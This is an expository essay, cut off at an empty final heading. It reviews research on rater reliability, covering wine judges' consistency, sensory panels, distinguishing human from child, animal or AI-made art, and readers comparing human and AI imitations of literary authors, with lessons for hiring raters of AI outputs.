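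But guessers don't have to use every award equally. If one gives bronze 45% of the time, silver 45%, and gold and no award 5% each, the chance of passing that test rises from 1.4% to 40%. A judge who gives only bronze and silver will pass every time. Pucilowski tells new judges that the rest of the panel can't catch out a colleague who never rejects a wine and never awards a gold, and he calls this pattern a way to spot a poor judge. The examiner therefore has to calculate each judge's chance of passing by guessing from how often that judge gives each award.

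An earlier proposal by Hodgson (2009), in *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?*, deals with this problem by using a measure called weighted kappa. It compares a judge's disagreement with himself to the disagreement that his own habits would produce by chance:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average disagreement observed / average disagreement expected by chance).

A judge's kappa is 1 if he repeats himself perfectly and about 0 if he does no better than chance. Disagreement can be counted in steps between awards, so that bronze against gold counts twice as much as bronze against silver. If a judge gives a repeated wine the same award 60% of the time and an award one step away the other 40%, his average disagreement is 0.4 steps. If he uses all four awards equally often, chance would produce an average of 1.25 steps, and his kappa is 1 − 0.4/1.25, or 0.68. If he uses only bronze and silver, equally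 often, chance would produce 0.5 steps, and his kappa is 1 − 0.4/0.5, or 0.2.

Hodgson suggested that a judge should need 0.7 to count as an expert, so even the first of these two would narrowly fail. Fewer than 30% of the judges in his study would have qualified. A competition that can tolerate one-step errors might reasonably set a lower threshold, though.

Hodgson and Cao applied their own test to the results of a major wine competition, and few judges passed. Many of those who failed had vast professional experience. Hodgson and Cao took this as a reason to doubt that experts can evaluate wines consistently in competitions.

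The results fit that conclusion, but they also make the test hard to use for hiring. If nearly everyone fails, the examiner can't tell whether the candidates are poor or the task is impossible, and new candidates won't help if the task is impossible. Changing the task first would make sense, either by shortening the sessions or by asking for a choice between two items instead of a score. Raters who compare two answers side by side already have an easier job than wine judges in one respect, because they don't have to remember the standard they applied an hour earlier.

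An accreditation test is also useful only if people who are consistent on the test items are reliable on others. *Evaluating the value of replicate tastings of a given wine* reports an experiment on this with members of the American Association of Wine Economists. Without knowing it, they tasted the same Sauvignon Blanc three times and the same Pinotage, a South African red, three times. They also tasted five other wines of each kind once. The tasters who were reliable on the repeated Sauvignon Blanc were largely the ones who were reliable on the other Sauvignon Blancs, but for Pinotage there was very little connection. Even a change of grape may be enough to make a test uninformative, so testing raters on history questions may not show who is reliable on medical ones.

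### A more favourable result from Australia

Some trials of wine experts have gone better. In *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters*, Gawel and Godden (2008) collected scores over 15 years from 571 people taking an advanced course in wine assessment. The participants, three-quarters of whom were winemakers, scored wines out of 20 for overall quality, in large flights that contained hidden duplicates.

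Gawel and Godden distinguished several kinds of repeatability. Suppose a taster gives three wines 14, 15 and 17 the first time and 16, 17 and 19 the second. Gawel and Godden would call this taster reliable, because the order and the gaps are the same, but not consistent, because every score rose by two points. About two-thirds of the tasters were significantly reliable on red wines and half on white wines. Most were consistent, and they put duplicates in the same quality category at rates that ranged from moderate to very high. The majority repeated their scores while spreading them widely, rather than giving every wine much the same score.

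The Australian results may differ from California's partly because the studies used different standards. "Significantly reliable" means only that a taster's two sets of scores are more alike than chance would explain, and the Australian tasters met that standard. Hodgson's standard, a kappa of 0.7, is much higher. When he applied it to the Australian tasters, fewer than 30% reached it, as in California.

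Gawel and Godden suggest that tasters did better on reds because they could see the colour. A deeply coloured red tends to have more flavour, so colour is a fair clue to quality on average. Tasters can also judge colour consistently, since a wine looks the same the second time even when their palate is tired. Some of the consistency on reds may therefore have come from sight rather than taste. An examiner can test taste alone by serving the wine in black glasses, and a test for raters can similarly remove the formatting from the text they judge.

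### Panels and the scores they produce

Competitions have panels because the organisers don't trust one palate. Gawel and Godden found that combining three tasters' scores made the results for red wines more consistent, though the benefit for whites was less clear. Bodington gives figures that help to show how much a panel can gain. In data from the 2019 State Fair, correlations between two judges' scores for the same wines were mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. If the typical correlation is 0.5 and the judges' errors are independent, the average of four judges should correlate with the average of another four at

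4 × 0.5 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.8.

If the correlation between individuals is 0.3, the correlation between panels is 0.63, and if it is 0.7, the correlation between panels is 0.90. So a panel can be reasonably dependable even when its members are not. This gives some support to the critic Tim Atkin's claim that experienced judges generally agree on a wine's merits. But the formula treats anything the judges have in common as signal, including a preference for dark wines.

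The judges' errors also stop being independent once they talk. Pucilowski's panels discussed their scores and could change them, and he considered it "far worse a crime" never to change a score than to change it too often. A judge who refused to change scores was unlikely to be invited back. But he had the clerk record each judge's first score before the discussion, which preserved one set of independent opinions. Anyone who lets raters confer should also record their first scores beforehand.

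Organisers can also check judges by measuring how well they agree with each other. In *Rate the Raters*, Bodington (2021) did this with 54 judges who had scored 2,811 wines in a commercial competition, without serving any hidden repeats. Most judges' scores correlated strongly and positively with their colleagues' scores, but about 10% of the judges gave scores that he couldn't distinguish from random ones. Those five or so people may have been guessing or may have had unusual tastes, and the method doesn't distinguish between the two. It is still easy enough to run on every judge all the time, and organisers can use the results to decide whom to test more closely.

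Experts in other fields also disagree with one another. Bodington cites *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, for similar variation in doctors' diagnoses, fingerprint identification and criminal sentencing. We shouldn't conclude that wine judges are uniquely poor at judging, and their willingness to take part in the trials counts in their favour.

Even good judges can produce bad results if the competition combines their scores badly. Hodgson studied wines entered in several competitions, and Alexander reports that 84% of those that won gold in one got no award in at least one other. This is less surprising than it looks, because a wine with a 60% chance of a medal at each competition would miss out at least once in three further competitions 78% of the time. Competitions also have different standards. *Quality Certification under Uncertainty* (De Nicolò and Dubois,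 2025) compares five of the largest and finds that 90 points earns a gold at Mundus Vini in Germany but a silver at the International Wine Challenge in Britain. About 30% of entries win medals at the first and 71% at the second. Hodgson's stronger finding is that a wine's result in one competition barely predicted its result in another. Different standards can't explain that, because a good wine should still do better than a poor one in both.

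De Nicolò and Dubois propose to adjust for each judge's scoring habits before combining the scores. Suppose one judge averages 85 points with a standard deviation of 5, and another averages 90 with a standard deviation of 2. Both give a wine 90. The wine is one standard deviation above the first judge's average and exactly at the second's, so on average it is half a standard deviation above. If the scores in the whole competition average 87 with a standard deviation of 4, the wine gets 87 + 4 × 0.5 = 89 points. The organisers then group wines whose scores don't differ significantly, so that a wine on 89 doesn't lose a medal to a wine on 90 because of noise.

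This adjustment works well for judges who are generous or strict, but it doesn't correct for inconsistent ones. It can even give them more influence, because it stretches a random scorer's narrow range of scores until they count as much as anyone else's. De Nicolò and Dubois report that the adjusted scores vary less than the raw ones, but their formula guarantees this whenever judges disagree at all, so it doesn't show that the adjusted scores are closer to the wines' real quality.

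### Why tasters can name a wine but not score it twice

Some tasters can identify wines blind, which seems much harder than giving the same wine the same score twice. Candidates for the title of Master Sommelier have to taste six wines blind and name the grape, the year and the place of origin, ideally down to the vineyard. Alexander says that 92% of them fail, usually after about ten years of preparation, but that the test is too hard for the rest to have passed by luck. The examiners don't publish detailed results.

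The Oxford and Cambridge match is better documented. A guesser choosing among ten equally likely grapes would correctly name four or more out of six only about once in 800 attempts, and the best competitors also got the country right. People who did well on the reds tended to do well on the whites, as we'd expect if they had a general skill. Most competitors missed the same wines, including a Grenache and a Friulano, so those wines were probably harder.

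The best-known evidence against wine experts seems to contradict this. In 2001 Frédéric Brochet of the University of Bordeaux gave 54 tasters a white wine and the same wine dyed red, and they described the dyed one in terms that suit red wine. Alexander found that the supposed experts were winemaking students, and that nobody had asked them whether the wine was red. They had to divide a list of descriptions between two glasses, and the obvious choice was to assign the red-wine terms to the glass that looked red. In an experiment by Bénédicte Pineau and colleagues, students who couldn't see the wines' colours but weren't deceived about them ranked the wines by berry flavour much better than chance, so people can evidently taste the difference even though a false colour can mislead them.

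Wines differ physically in ways that people can taste. Sauvignon Blanc gets its smell of passionfruit and grapefruit from a few sulphur compounds, one of which people can detect at less than a billionth of a gram per litre. Tasters learn to connect these smells with names. The British critic Jilly Goolden told Storr that the Gamay grape smells to her of rubber soles on a hot road, so she recognises the grape when she smells that in a glass.

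This kind of learning requires correction. A student who guesses "Gamay" can check the label immediately. A score of 91 points can't be checked this way, and a teacher can only offer another opinion. Tasters can therefore spend ten years getting better at naming wines without getting any better at scoring them.

To score a wine's quality, a judge has to notice the fruit, acidity, tannin and so on, and then also decide how much each one matters. Gawel and Godden point out that training doesn't ensure that experts weigh these things alike. One expert's weights may also change over time. A judge who minds acidity more after lunch will score the same wine differently even if he detects the same amount of acid. James Hutchinson, a chemist who coached the Cambridge team, believes that anyone can learn to detect aromas, but the *NZ Herald* reports that he shares Hodgson's doubts about ranking wines.

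Wines have no true scores, so researchers have tried using price instead. The psychologist Richard Wiseman asked 578 members of the public to tell wines under £5 from wines over £10, and they were right 53% of the time for whites and 47% for reds. Experts may do a little better. In the analysis of 6,175 tastings, they rated a wine that cost ten times as much about seven points higher out of 100, but the difference wasn't quite statistically significant. In a separate trial of seven sparkling wines, neither novices nor experts consistently preferred a £400 champagne to an £18 one.

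These results are weak evidence about judges, because price reflects scarcity and fame as well as quality, and a judge who ignores fame will disagree with it. We can be more confident that tasters are influenced by what they think they are drinking. Bodington describes an experiment by Robert Ashton in which judges rated New Jersey wines higher when told they came from California, and Californian wines lower when told they came from New Jersey. Pucilowski saw the opposite effect when he told a panel that its Cabernets came from Napa Valley, California's most famous wine region. The judges expected so much that they gave none of the 30 or 40 wines a gold medal, and he stopped telling judges where wines came from.

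### How food companies choose their tasters

Food companies use tasting panels more modestly, mostly to find out whether products differ and how. These questions have checkable answers. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a standard for selecting and training panel members, ISO 8586. It also publishes standards for particular tests, including ISO 4120 for the odd-one-out test and ISO 8587 for ranking.

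In their textbook on wine evaluation, Amerine and Roessler compare odd-one-out test results with what chance alone would produce. A candidate who guesses on six sets of three will get at least five right about 2% of the time. But a candidate with a d′ of 1, who is right 42% of the time in this design, will score that high only about 5% of the time. A screening test this short is useful only if the differences are large enough for a good taster to find nearly every time.

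For a ranking test, the examiner might dissolve increasing amounts of sugar in four glasses of water, shuffle them and ask the candidate to put them in order of sweetness. She knows the correct order because she measured out the sugar herself. There are 24 possible orders, so a guesser has about a 4% chance of finding the right one, or 17% if the examiner allows one swap between neighbouring glasses. A candidate who consistently reversed the order would fail this test but could pass one that only used hidden repeats.

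In *Taste Thresholds*, Vierra insists that a panel show it can detect a difference between two samples before anyone asks which it prefers. A preference between samples the panel can't tell apart is only noise. The same rule would be useful for raters. If they can't find the error that separates two answers, their choice is weak evidence of which is more accurate.

Passing such tests doesn't make someone a good judge of quality, as the State Fair's experience shows. A restaurateur who judged at the fair told Lake Tahoe News, in *South Lake Tahoe restaurateur judges State Fair wine competition* (2013), that applicants had to pass a sensory exam run by the University of California, Davis, and that the preparatory course covered common defects in wine. Pucilowski says the exam was designed to measure consistency, and he doubts whether any exam could identify a good judge. After years of testing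 people, most of whom had taken that exam or a similar one, he told them that they were not that consistent. The fair has since dropped the requirement.

High sensitivity can even make a taster less suitable for some tasks. Pucilowski distinguishes flaws from faults. A trace of vinegar may add to a wine's complexity, but a larger amount ruins it, and the point where a flaw becomes a fault varies from judge to judge. A taster who detects vinegar at a tenth of the usual concentration is ideal for checking whether a batch has started to spoil, but as a competition judge may reject wines that nearly everyone else would enjoy. The *Review on sensory analysis of wine*, from the International Organisation of Vine and Wine (OIV), advises laboratories to choose assessors to suit the aim of the test, and to record each one's performance if they want accreditation.

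## Paintings by artists, children, animals and AI

An examiner who knows who or what made a painting can mark any answer about its origin, whereas nobody can look up a wine's true score. Psychologists have used this to test the common complaint about modern art that a child could have painted it.

### Abstract painters against children and apes

In *Seeing the Mind Behind the Art*, Hawley-Dolan and Winner (2011) tested the complaint on abstract expressionism, the movement of Mark Rothko and Franz Kline, whose paintings show colour and line rather than recognisable objects. They paired 30 paintings by professionals with 30 by small children, apes, monkeys and elephants. According to a summary by Ross (2011), the paintings in each pair had to match in at least two of colour, line quality, brushstroke and medium. For each pair, 40 psychology students and 32 art students said which painting they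 liked more and which was the better work of art.

The first ten pairs of paintings had no labels, and the students didn't know that a child or an animal had made one painting in each pair. In the other 20 pairs, according to *What Gaze Fixation and Pupil Dilation Can Tell Us About Perceived Differences* (Alvarez, Winner and colleagues, 2015), one painting had the label "artist" and the other "child", "monkey" or "elephant". The labels were correct in half of these pairs and swapped in the other half.

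In *A child couldn't paint that*, Yong (2011) says the students typically picked the professional's painting only 60% to 70% of the time. Both groups picked it more often when asked which painting was better.

Hawley-Dolan and Winner had expected the art students to do better on both questions, but the students did better only on liking. The Psychologist's *Big Picture* (2011) reports that the two groups' judgments of quality did not differ. A few years of art school seem to have affected these students' preferences more than their ability to judge quality. But they were undergraduates with an average age of 20, so the result is weak evidence about curators or critics.

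The labels influenced the students less than labels influence wine drinkers. False labels didn't make either group less likely to pick the professional's painting. Correct labels made the psychology students, but not the art students, more likely to call it the better work. Hawley-Dolan and Winner think a side-by-side comparison is a better test than the anecdotes about critics who admired a chimpanzee's work, because the viewer can see the difference. This is mildly encouraging for AI raters, who also compare pairs, although they can't see a false date in a history answer the way they can see a brushstroke.

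The result for liking is less certain than the result for quality. Alvarez and colleagues showed 12 of the pairs to another group of psychology students and recorded their eye movements. An equipment failure destroyed some of the spoken answers, leaving those of 25 students. These students liked the artist's painting more only 47% of the time, which is no better than chance, but judged it the better work 69% of the time. They always answered the question about liking first and then saw the pair for another 20 seconds, which may have helped them judge quality.

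Still, the same people gave very different answers about the same pictures when the question changed. A company that asks its raters "Which do you prefer?" may therefore collect different preference data from one that asks "Which is better?"

### What the viewers noticed

A viewer may judge the professional's painting to be better without being able to say who made it, so Snapper, Oranç and colleagues (2015), in *Your kid could not have done that*, asked directly which painting in each pair was the artist's. People who didn't know abstract expressionism were right more often than chance, whether they saw the paintings in pairs or one at a time. They relied on how intentional and structured each painting looked. Winner (2018) concludes that "Lay viewers see more in abstract art than they realize."

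People don't always recognise a painting as an artist's work. Behavioral Scientist's *You Can’t Ape It* reports that only 12% of participants thought one painting by Joan Mitchell was by an artist, though another of her works had sold for more than $11.9 million. A test using only paintings like that one would have suggested that the public can't recognise abstract art at all. The average score therefore depends on which paintings the researchers chose.

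Children can also do the task without labels. In *Can Young Children Distinguish Abstract Expressionist Art From Superficially Similar Works*, Nissel, Hawley-Dolan and Winner showed 18 pairs to children aged 4 to 7 and 8 to 10, and even the younger group could pick out the artists' works. When labels were added, the children often chose the painting labelled as a child's or an animal's, whether or not the label was right, and sometimes explained that it was really good for an elephant. These children were giving credit for effort, which is reasonable but doesn't answer the question. An adult rater who knows that one answer came from a small, cheap AI model could make the same allowance.

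Viewers may be recognising the work of an adult human rather than good art. In *Traces of Intentionality*, Straffon, Perea‐García and colleagues (2025) replaced the famous painters with adults who had no art training and only two minutes for each painting. They mixed these paintings with chimpanzees' work and showed 20 of them, one at a time, to 68 people. The viewers identified the maker's species correctly 69% of the time, about as often as the students in 2011 picked the professionals. The two tests are too different for a direct comparison, but viewers evidently don't need a master's painting to notice intention. To test whether viewers can recognise artistic quality, the examiner would need imitations by competent adults who had studied Rothko.

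Some of the 69% also came from surface cues. The chimpanzees had used oil paint, sometimes with their fingers, while the people had used brushes and water-based paint. Straffon and colleagues gave half the participants altered copies with matching colours and a slight blur. Their statistical model implies that a typical viewer would identify a typical chimpanzee painting about 74% of the time in the original and 64% in the altered copy, compared with 73% and 71% for a human painting. But the blur also removed brush and finger marks, which can show purpose as well as materials, so an examiner who removes surface cues may also remove some evidence of quality.

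### Group averages and individual skill

All of these studies report that a group did better than chance, which is much less useful than it sounds for deciding whether to hire a particular member of the group.

The 72 students in 2011 each judged ten pairs without labels, making 720 judgments. Suppose they picked the professional's painting 432 times, or 60% of the time. A group of guessers would do that well less than once in a million attempts, so at least one student must have been responding to the paintings. But a student with the average score got six out of ten, and 38% of guessers would get at least six. The group result is nearly certain because it pools hundreds of choices, but it doesn't show which students could tell the paintings apart.

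An average of 60% could also come from very different groups of people. Everyone might have a slight ability and be right 60% of the time, or one person in five might always be right while the other four guess (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%). Testing individuals would help a company choose better raters only in the second case.

The spread of scores can distinguish the two groups. On a test of 30 pairs, luck alone would give the first group's scores a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, compared with about 22 in the second group. The average could also reflect the difficulty of the pairs rather than the skill of the people. If one pair in five is obvious to everybody and everybody guesses on the rest, everyone will average 60%.

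Untrained people's success also makes it hard to identify experts with such a test. Suppose 10 of 100 applicants are experts, and 70% of experts and 65% of novices pass. About 7 experts and 58 or 59 novices will pass, so experts make up 10.7% of those who pass, compared with 10% of those who applied. The test can still exclude people who click at random, which may be useful to a company with thousands of anonymous applicants. To find experts, the company needs items that experts get right and novices get wrong. The 2011 quality question did not separate art students from psychology students, so those pairs would be a poor choice.

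### When the imitation comes from an image generator

A chimpanzee isn't trying to paint like Rothko, but AI image generators can imitate almost any style from a written description. Their imitations are often attractive in their own right.

*Organic or Diffused* (Ha, Passananti and colleagues, 2024) collected 280 works by 53 artists in seven styles, from anime to watercolour. Software wrote captions for some of these works, and five generators, including Midjourney v6 and DALL-E 3, produced 350 images from the captions. To remove surface cues, the researchers cropped out the artists' signatures and made every picture square. Each participant saw 20 images, one at a time, and said whether a human or an AI had made each one.

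The researchers tested three groups: ordinary internet users, professional artists who volunteered through social media, and 13 professional artists they knew had experience identifying AI images. For d′, a hit is an AI image called AI, and a false alarm is human art called AI.

| Group | People | Correct | Human art called AI | AI images called human | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General users | 177 | 59% | 41% | 41% | 0.5 |
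| Professional artists | 3,803 | 75% | 24% | 25% | 1.4 |
| Experienced experts | 13 | 83% | 21% | 15% | 1.9 |

This test separates trained people from untrained ones, unlike the paired paintings of 2011. The researchers picked the 13 experts by reputation, which worked better here than in Burgman and colleagues' workshops, probably because the reputation was for this exact task. The accuracy figures are a little too high, though, because Ha and colleagues left out "not sure" answers, so people who answered only on easy images would look more accurate than they were. The experts made at most 260 judgments in total, so their true accuracy could easily be a few points higher or lower.

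The professional artists' advantage over general users depended on the style. Professionals judged 82% of cartoons correctly but only 66% of oil and acrylic paintings, compared with 57% for general users on those paintings. A test that used only oil and acrylic paintings would have made the professionals look much less skilled.

Ha and colleagues asked the experts to explain how they would recognise six AI images that had fooled many of the other professionals. The experts pointed to errors that someone without training could miss even after a long look. Some clues came from knowing how artists work. One sketch had lines that looked like pencil and others that looked like charcoal, though an artist would normally keep to one. In a portrait, the light in the two eyes didn't match, and the ends of the hair flowed the wrong way. Other clues came from knowing what paint can do. Watercolour is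 transparent and painters work from light to dark, so they leave the paper bare where they want white. Two of the watercolours had white on top of dark areas, which transparent paint can't produce.

The experts mistook about a fifth of the human works for AI, and many were frustrated when they learned this. In one painting of a moonlit bedroom, the shadow of a window latch didn't quite line up with the latch. The experts took this as a sign of AI, but the human artist had been careless. They had noticed a real fault that was relevant to the painting's quality, and a test of who made the picture would mark them down for it.

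Hive, a commercial program for detecting AI images, was right 98% of the time and never labelled human art as AI. It had learned from examples which images come from generators, but nothing suggests that it can tell a good painting from a bad one.

### Fifty pictures and 11,000 people

In autumn 2024, Scott Alexander set readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, a harder test, which he describes in *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* It had 50 pictures, 24 by humans and 26 by AI, in styles from Renaissance painting to digital art. He rejected AI pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands, and avoided the glossy look that many people associated with DALL-E. He also tried to avoid easily identifiable human pictures, such as those with legible text. The test therefore measured how well people could tell AI pictures from human ones without the usual giveaways, and he says it doesn't represent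 the images people normally see.

The participants, about 11,000 people, were right 60.6% of the time on average, and professional artists were right 66% of the time. People who hated AI art scored 64%, and professional artists who hated it scored 68%. The artists did worse than Ha and colleagues' professionals, but that doesn't mean they were less able, because Ha and colleagues hadn't limited their test to the AI images with the fewest visible errors.

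*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed the answers and found a similar gap. People who called themselves experts in human art averaged 66.9%, while those who knew nothing about it averaged 59.0%. On 50 pictures, luck alone gives a person's score a standard deviation of about 7 points, nearly the size of that gap. Even if everyone within each group were equally able, a randomly chosen expert would fail to outscore a randomly chosen novice roughly one time in five, and differences in ability within the groups would probably make this more common. Like the credentials discussed earlier, expertise in art predicts an individual's score only loosely.

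Much of the difficulty arose because people assumed that anything resembling an oil painting was human and anything resembling a digital image was AI, even though Alexander had warned them not to. By his estimate, they would have called 75% of a balanced set of nineteenth-century pictures human, but only 31% of a balanced set of digital ones. They judged all the AI-made Impressionist pictures to be human, and the only human-made one, a view of a French village by Paul Gauguin, to be AI. Following a bad rule like this is worse than guessing, because a rater makes the same mistake every time instead of spreading mistakes evenly.

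At the other extreme, five people got 49 out of 50. Alexander wondered how much of this was luck and what they would score on a retest. If all 11,000 people were right 60% of the time, almost certainly none of them would score that high. Someone who is right 80% of the time would get at least 49 about once in 5,000 attempts, and someone who is right 90% of the time about once in 30. These five would probably score below 98% on new pictures but far above the average.

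That assumes they took the test honestly and didn't know the pictures. The test was online and unsupervised, and Chen and colleagues report that only about half of the respondents in their main analysis said they had seen none of the pictures before. A company that found five such people among its applicants should be pleased, but should test them again with new pictures before relying on their judgment.

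Alexander had also tried an early version on a friend who makes digital art. She was good at identifying AI pictures, and especially disliked one called *Ancient Gate*, which he had admired. She said that in real pictures "the details have logic to them," but that this one's ornaments didn't resemble anything, its matching discs were different sizes, and a row of arches trailed off halfway.

Her verdict on the origin of *Ancient Gate* was not unusual, since only about 9% of the people who hadn't picked it as their favourite thought a human had made it. Her reasons were much better evidence of skill, because they identified faults that someone else could check. An examiner who asks for reasons as well as choices can learn more from each item, but must then judge the reasons.

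### Which pictures people liked

Alexander asked everyone to name a favourite picture. AI had made the two most popular and six of the top ten. This shows that these AI pictures could compete with well-regarded human ones when nobody knew which was which, much as the Californian wines did with the French ones in 1976. It doesn't show a strong preference for AI art, because AI had made just over half of the pictures in the test, and Chen and colleagues put AI's share of all favourites at 55.6%. Impressionist pictures were also popular, and nearly all of those in the test were AI-made. Without them, human artists take the top two places and six of the top ten.

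People also believed that a human had made their own favourite picture 77% of the time, while other people believed this about the same pictures 55% of the time. Chen and colleagues estimate the difference at 22 percentage points after adjusting for how readily each person said "human" and for each picture's general appearance. The difference was almost identical for human and AI favourites, so people were more accurate about their human favourites and less accurate about their AI ones. In signal detection theory, this means they had a lower threshold for calling a picture human if they liked it. Experts in human art did this as much as everyone else.

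The people who most disliked AI art were the most accurate group overall at telling it from human art, at 64%. Yet 47% of them chose an AI picture as their favourite, and only a fifth of those people realised that it was AI. This may not be inconsistent, since someone can dislike most AI art and still admire an exceptional example.

People named their favourite after judging all 50 pictures, so some may have liked a picture more because they already thought a human had made it, rather than the other way round. Either way, asking who made something is a risky way to measure how well people judge quality. If an examiner asks which of two contract reviews the lawyer wrote, a rater may just name the one they enjoyed reading. That rater would pass only if the lawyer's review was more enjoyable than the imitator's, regardless of which was legally sounder.

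In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025) separated preference from detection more cleanly by testing them on different groups of people. They paired 50 lesser-known works by famous painters with pictures in the same painters' styles made by DALL-E 2, an older generator. They asked 127 people which picture in each pair they liked more, and this group preferred the AI pictures. They asked another 137 people which picture a computer had made, and this group was right slightly more often than chance. The AI pictures that people liked most, relative to the paintings they were paired with, also tended to be the easiest to identify (correlation 0.42).

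So people could like the imitation better and still, when asked, have some idea that it was the imitation. Their preference doesn't show that the AI pictures were better art, because Van Hees and colleagues deliberately avoided the painters' famous works and showed each image at only 200 by 200 pixels. At that size, nobody could see the brushwork, or most of the faults that Ha and colleagues' experts relied on. Self-reported experience of art made no significant difference to either result, perhaps also because the images were so small. An examiner who wants to find skilled raters has to give them enough detail to use their skill.

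### Newer generators and ageing clues

The tests by Alexander and by Ha and colleagues used images from the generators of 2024. Newer studies give mixed results, mostly because they use different kinds of images.

*Judging AI-generated paintings* (Huang, Shen and Gan, 2026) paired six historical paintings with close counterparts made with Stable Diffusion 3.5. The counterparts were chosen from 120 candidates because they resembled the originals and had no conspicuous errors. In a test of 356 people in March 2025, participants chose the picture in each pair that they thought was AI-generated. They were right 54.9% of the time.

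Results for individual paintings varied widely around that average. For a loosely painted portrait of a drinker by Frans Hals, 86% of people identified the AI version. Only 33% did so for Grant Wood's *American Gothic*, the stern portrait of a man with a pitchfork and a woman beside him, and the rest took the AI version for the original. Huang and colleagues suggest that Wood's smooth surfaces and rigid poses match what people expect from AI, although they can't confirm it. Anyone who knew the painting could have gotten this pair right, but the researchers recruited people through a Chinese survey platform, and many may never have seen it.

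Pairs like this one could expose a mistake that most raters share. Before using them, the examiner would have to check that people who get them right are looking carefully rather than remembering a famous picture.

Training helped less clearly than in 2024. People with no art background scored 46.6%, those with some scored 58.4%, and those with a professional background scored 52.6%. With only 57 professionals, the gap between them and the middle group could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that professional training makes people worse. Six pairs are also far too few to measure one person's ability. If everyone had had the same chance of getting each pair right, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 19 points. The actual standard deviation was 23, so luck accounts for roughly two-thirds of the variance.

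People do much better with portrait photographs. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that participants correctly identified about 85% of AI portraits and 86% of real ones. They identified 80.4% of the ChatGPT-4o images and 88.9% of those from Google's Imagen 3. Accuracy was 88.5% for people in their twenties and 80.5% for those in their forties. More confident people tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was only 0.38, so a company shouldn't use confidence to choose raters. Everyone knows what a face looks like, so these results don't show that people have become better at judging paintings.

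None of these studies used a generator from 2026, and their results may not last. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) warns that clues that exposed older generators may not work on newer ones, although viewers may also learn new clues as they see more AI images. Ha and colleagues may have seen older clues fail in 2024, when their experts identified at least 87% of the images from each of four other generators but only 65% of those from Adobe Firefly, which was then fairly new. Ha and colleagues think the experts had become too used to the faults of the popular generators, but the difference could be luck, because the percentages suggest that the experts judged only about 23 Firefly images.

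Some kinds of knowledge will probably go out of date faster than others. A rater who has memorised how one generator draws hands may lose that advantage at the next release. Knowing how watercolour behaves will stay useful for judging a painting, even if generators eventually reproduce that behaviour so well that it no longer helps raters tell who made the picture.

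## Literary writing and AI imitations

Language models can imitate novelists as readily as image generators imitate painters, and most raters of language models mostly read text. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) describes an experiment in which 28 trained writers and three AI models imitated 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes the same experiment with a smaller group of lay readers and adds interviews with the writers.

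### Imitating fifty authors

Nearly all the writers had finished or were taking a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing, at programmes such as the Iowa Writers' Workshop. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since overtaken by newer models. Writers and models received the same instructions, which contained 20 passages by the author they were to imitate, a description of the author's style, and a summary of one more passage. They had to write that passage from the summary in up to 450 words. The writers chose which authors to imitate, had no deadline and earned $75 per passage. Three writers imitated each author, and the researchers paired each of the 150 human passages with an AI one.

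The same 28 writers then judged the passages, but never their own work. Chakrabarty and colleagues assumed that good writers are also likely to be good readers, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. The lay readers were college graduates recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Readers saw two unlabelled passages in random order and picked the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's real passage and picked the imitation that was closer in style. The researchers never asked anyone to choose between an imitation and the real passage, because readers might have recognised the real one or looked it up.

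Trained readers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs, while lay readers preferred it in 44%, a slight lean towards AI. These figures are majority votes of three trained readers or five lay readers per pair, and majority voting exaggerates individual preferences. Chakrabarty and colleagues' results for individuals imply that a single trained reader chose the human passage about 73% of the time. A company that hires one rater per pair should expect a rate closer to 73%.

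With 150 pairs, 44% is too close to an even split to show a real preference for AI, but the larger group of 516 lay readers did prefer it, choosing the AI passage about 57% of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) describes a study by Porter and Machery in which non-expert readers rated poems by GPT-3.5, an older model, above those of canonical poets for rhythm and beauty, and were more likely to think a human had written the AI poems.

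### How far the readers agreed

The trained readers agreed with one another much more than the lay readers did. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with κ (kappa), a version of the measure Hodgson used to compare a wine judge with himself. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. For writing quality, κ was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among lay readers. Two people who each pick the human passage 73% of the time, independently of each other, will agree on 61% of pairs. A κ of 0.41 means that agreement between two trained readers was 41% of the way from 61% to 100%, or about 77%. Two lay readers agreed on about 55% of pairs, compared with 51% expected by chance.

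Some lay readers may have been guessing, or they may have had firm but different tastes. To guard against guessing, Chakrabarty and colleagues required a short written explanation of each choice, excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, and used detection software to exclude people whose explanations came from a chatbot. Repeating some comparisons without telling the readers would be a better check.

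A large group's average verdict can be repeatable even when its members agree little with one another. If κ is treated as a rough correlation, the formula used earlier for wine panels gives a correlation of about 0.62 between the average verdicts of two groups of 19 lay readers, and about 0.68 between those of two panels of three trained readers. A company could therefore get nearly the same repeatability by paying for many more lay readers. But their verdicts would differ from the trained readers', since the lay group favoured the AI passages that the trained group mostly rejected.

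*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can learn a crowd's taste in fiction. The researchers collected 43,827 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum, in which one story had clearly more upvotes than the other, and trained reward models to predict the winner. The best models agreed with the votes on 78% of new pairs. The researchers then used a reward model to pick the best and worst of 64 AI stories for each of 40 prompts. Crowd workers preferred the story it ranked best only 56.4% of the time, so a model trained on one crowd's votes on human stories only weakly predicted another crowd's opinion of AI stories.

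### The reversal after fine-tuning

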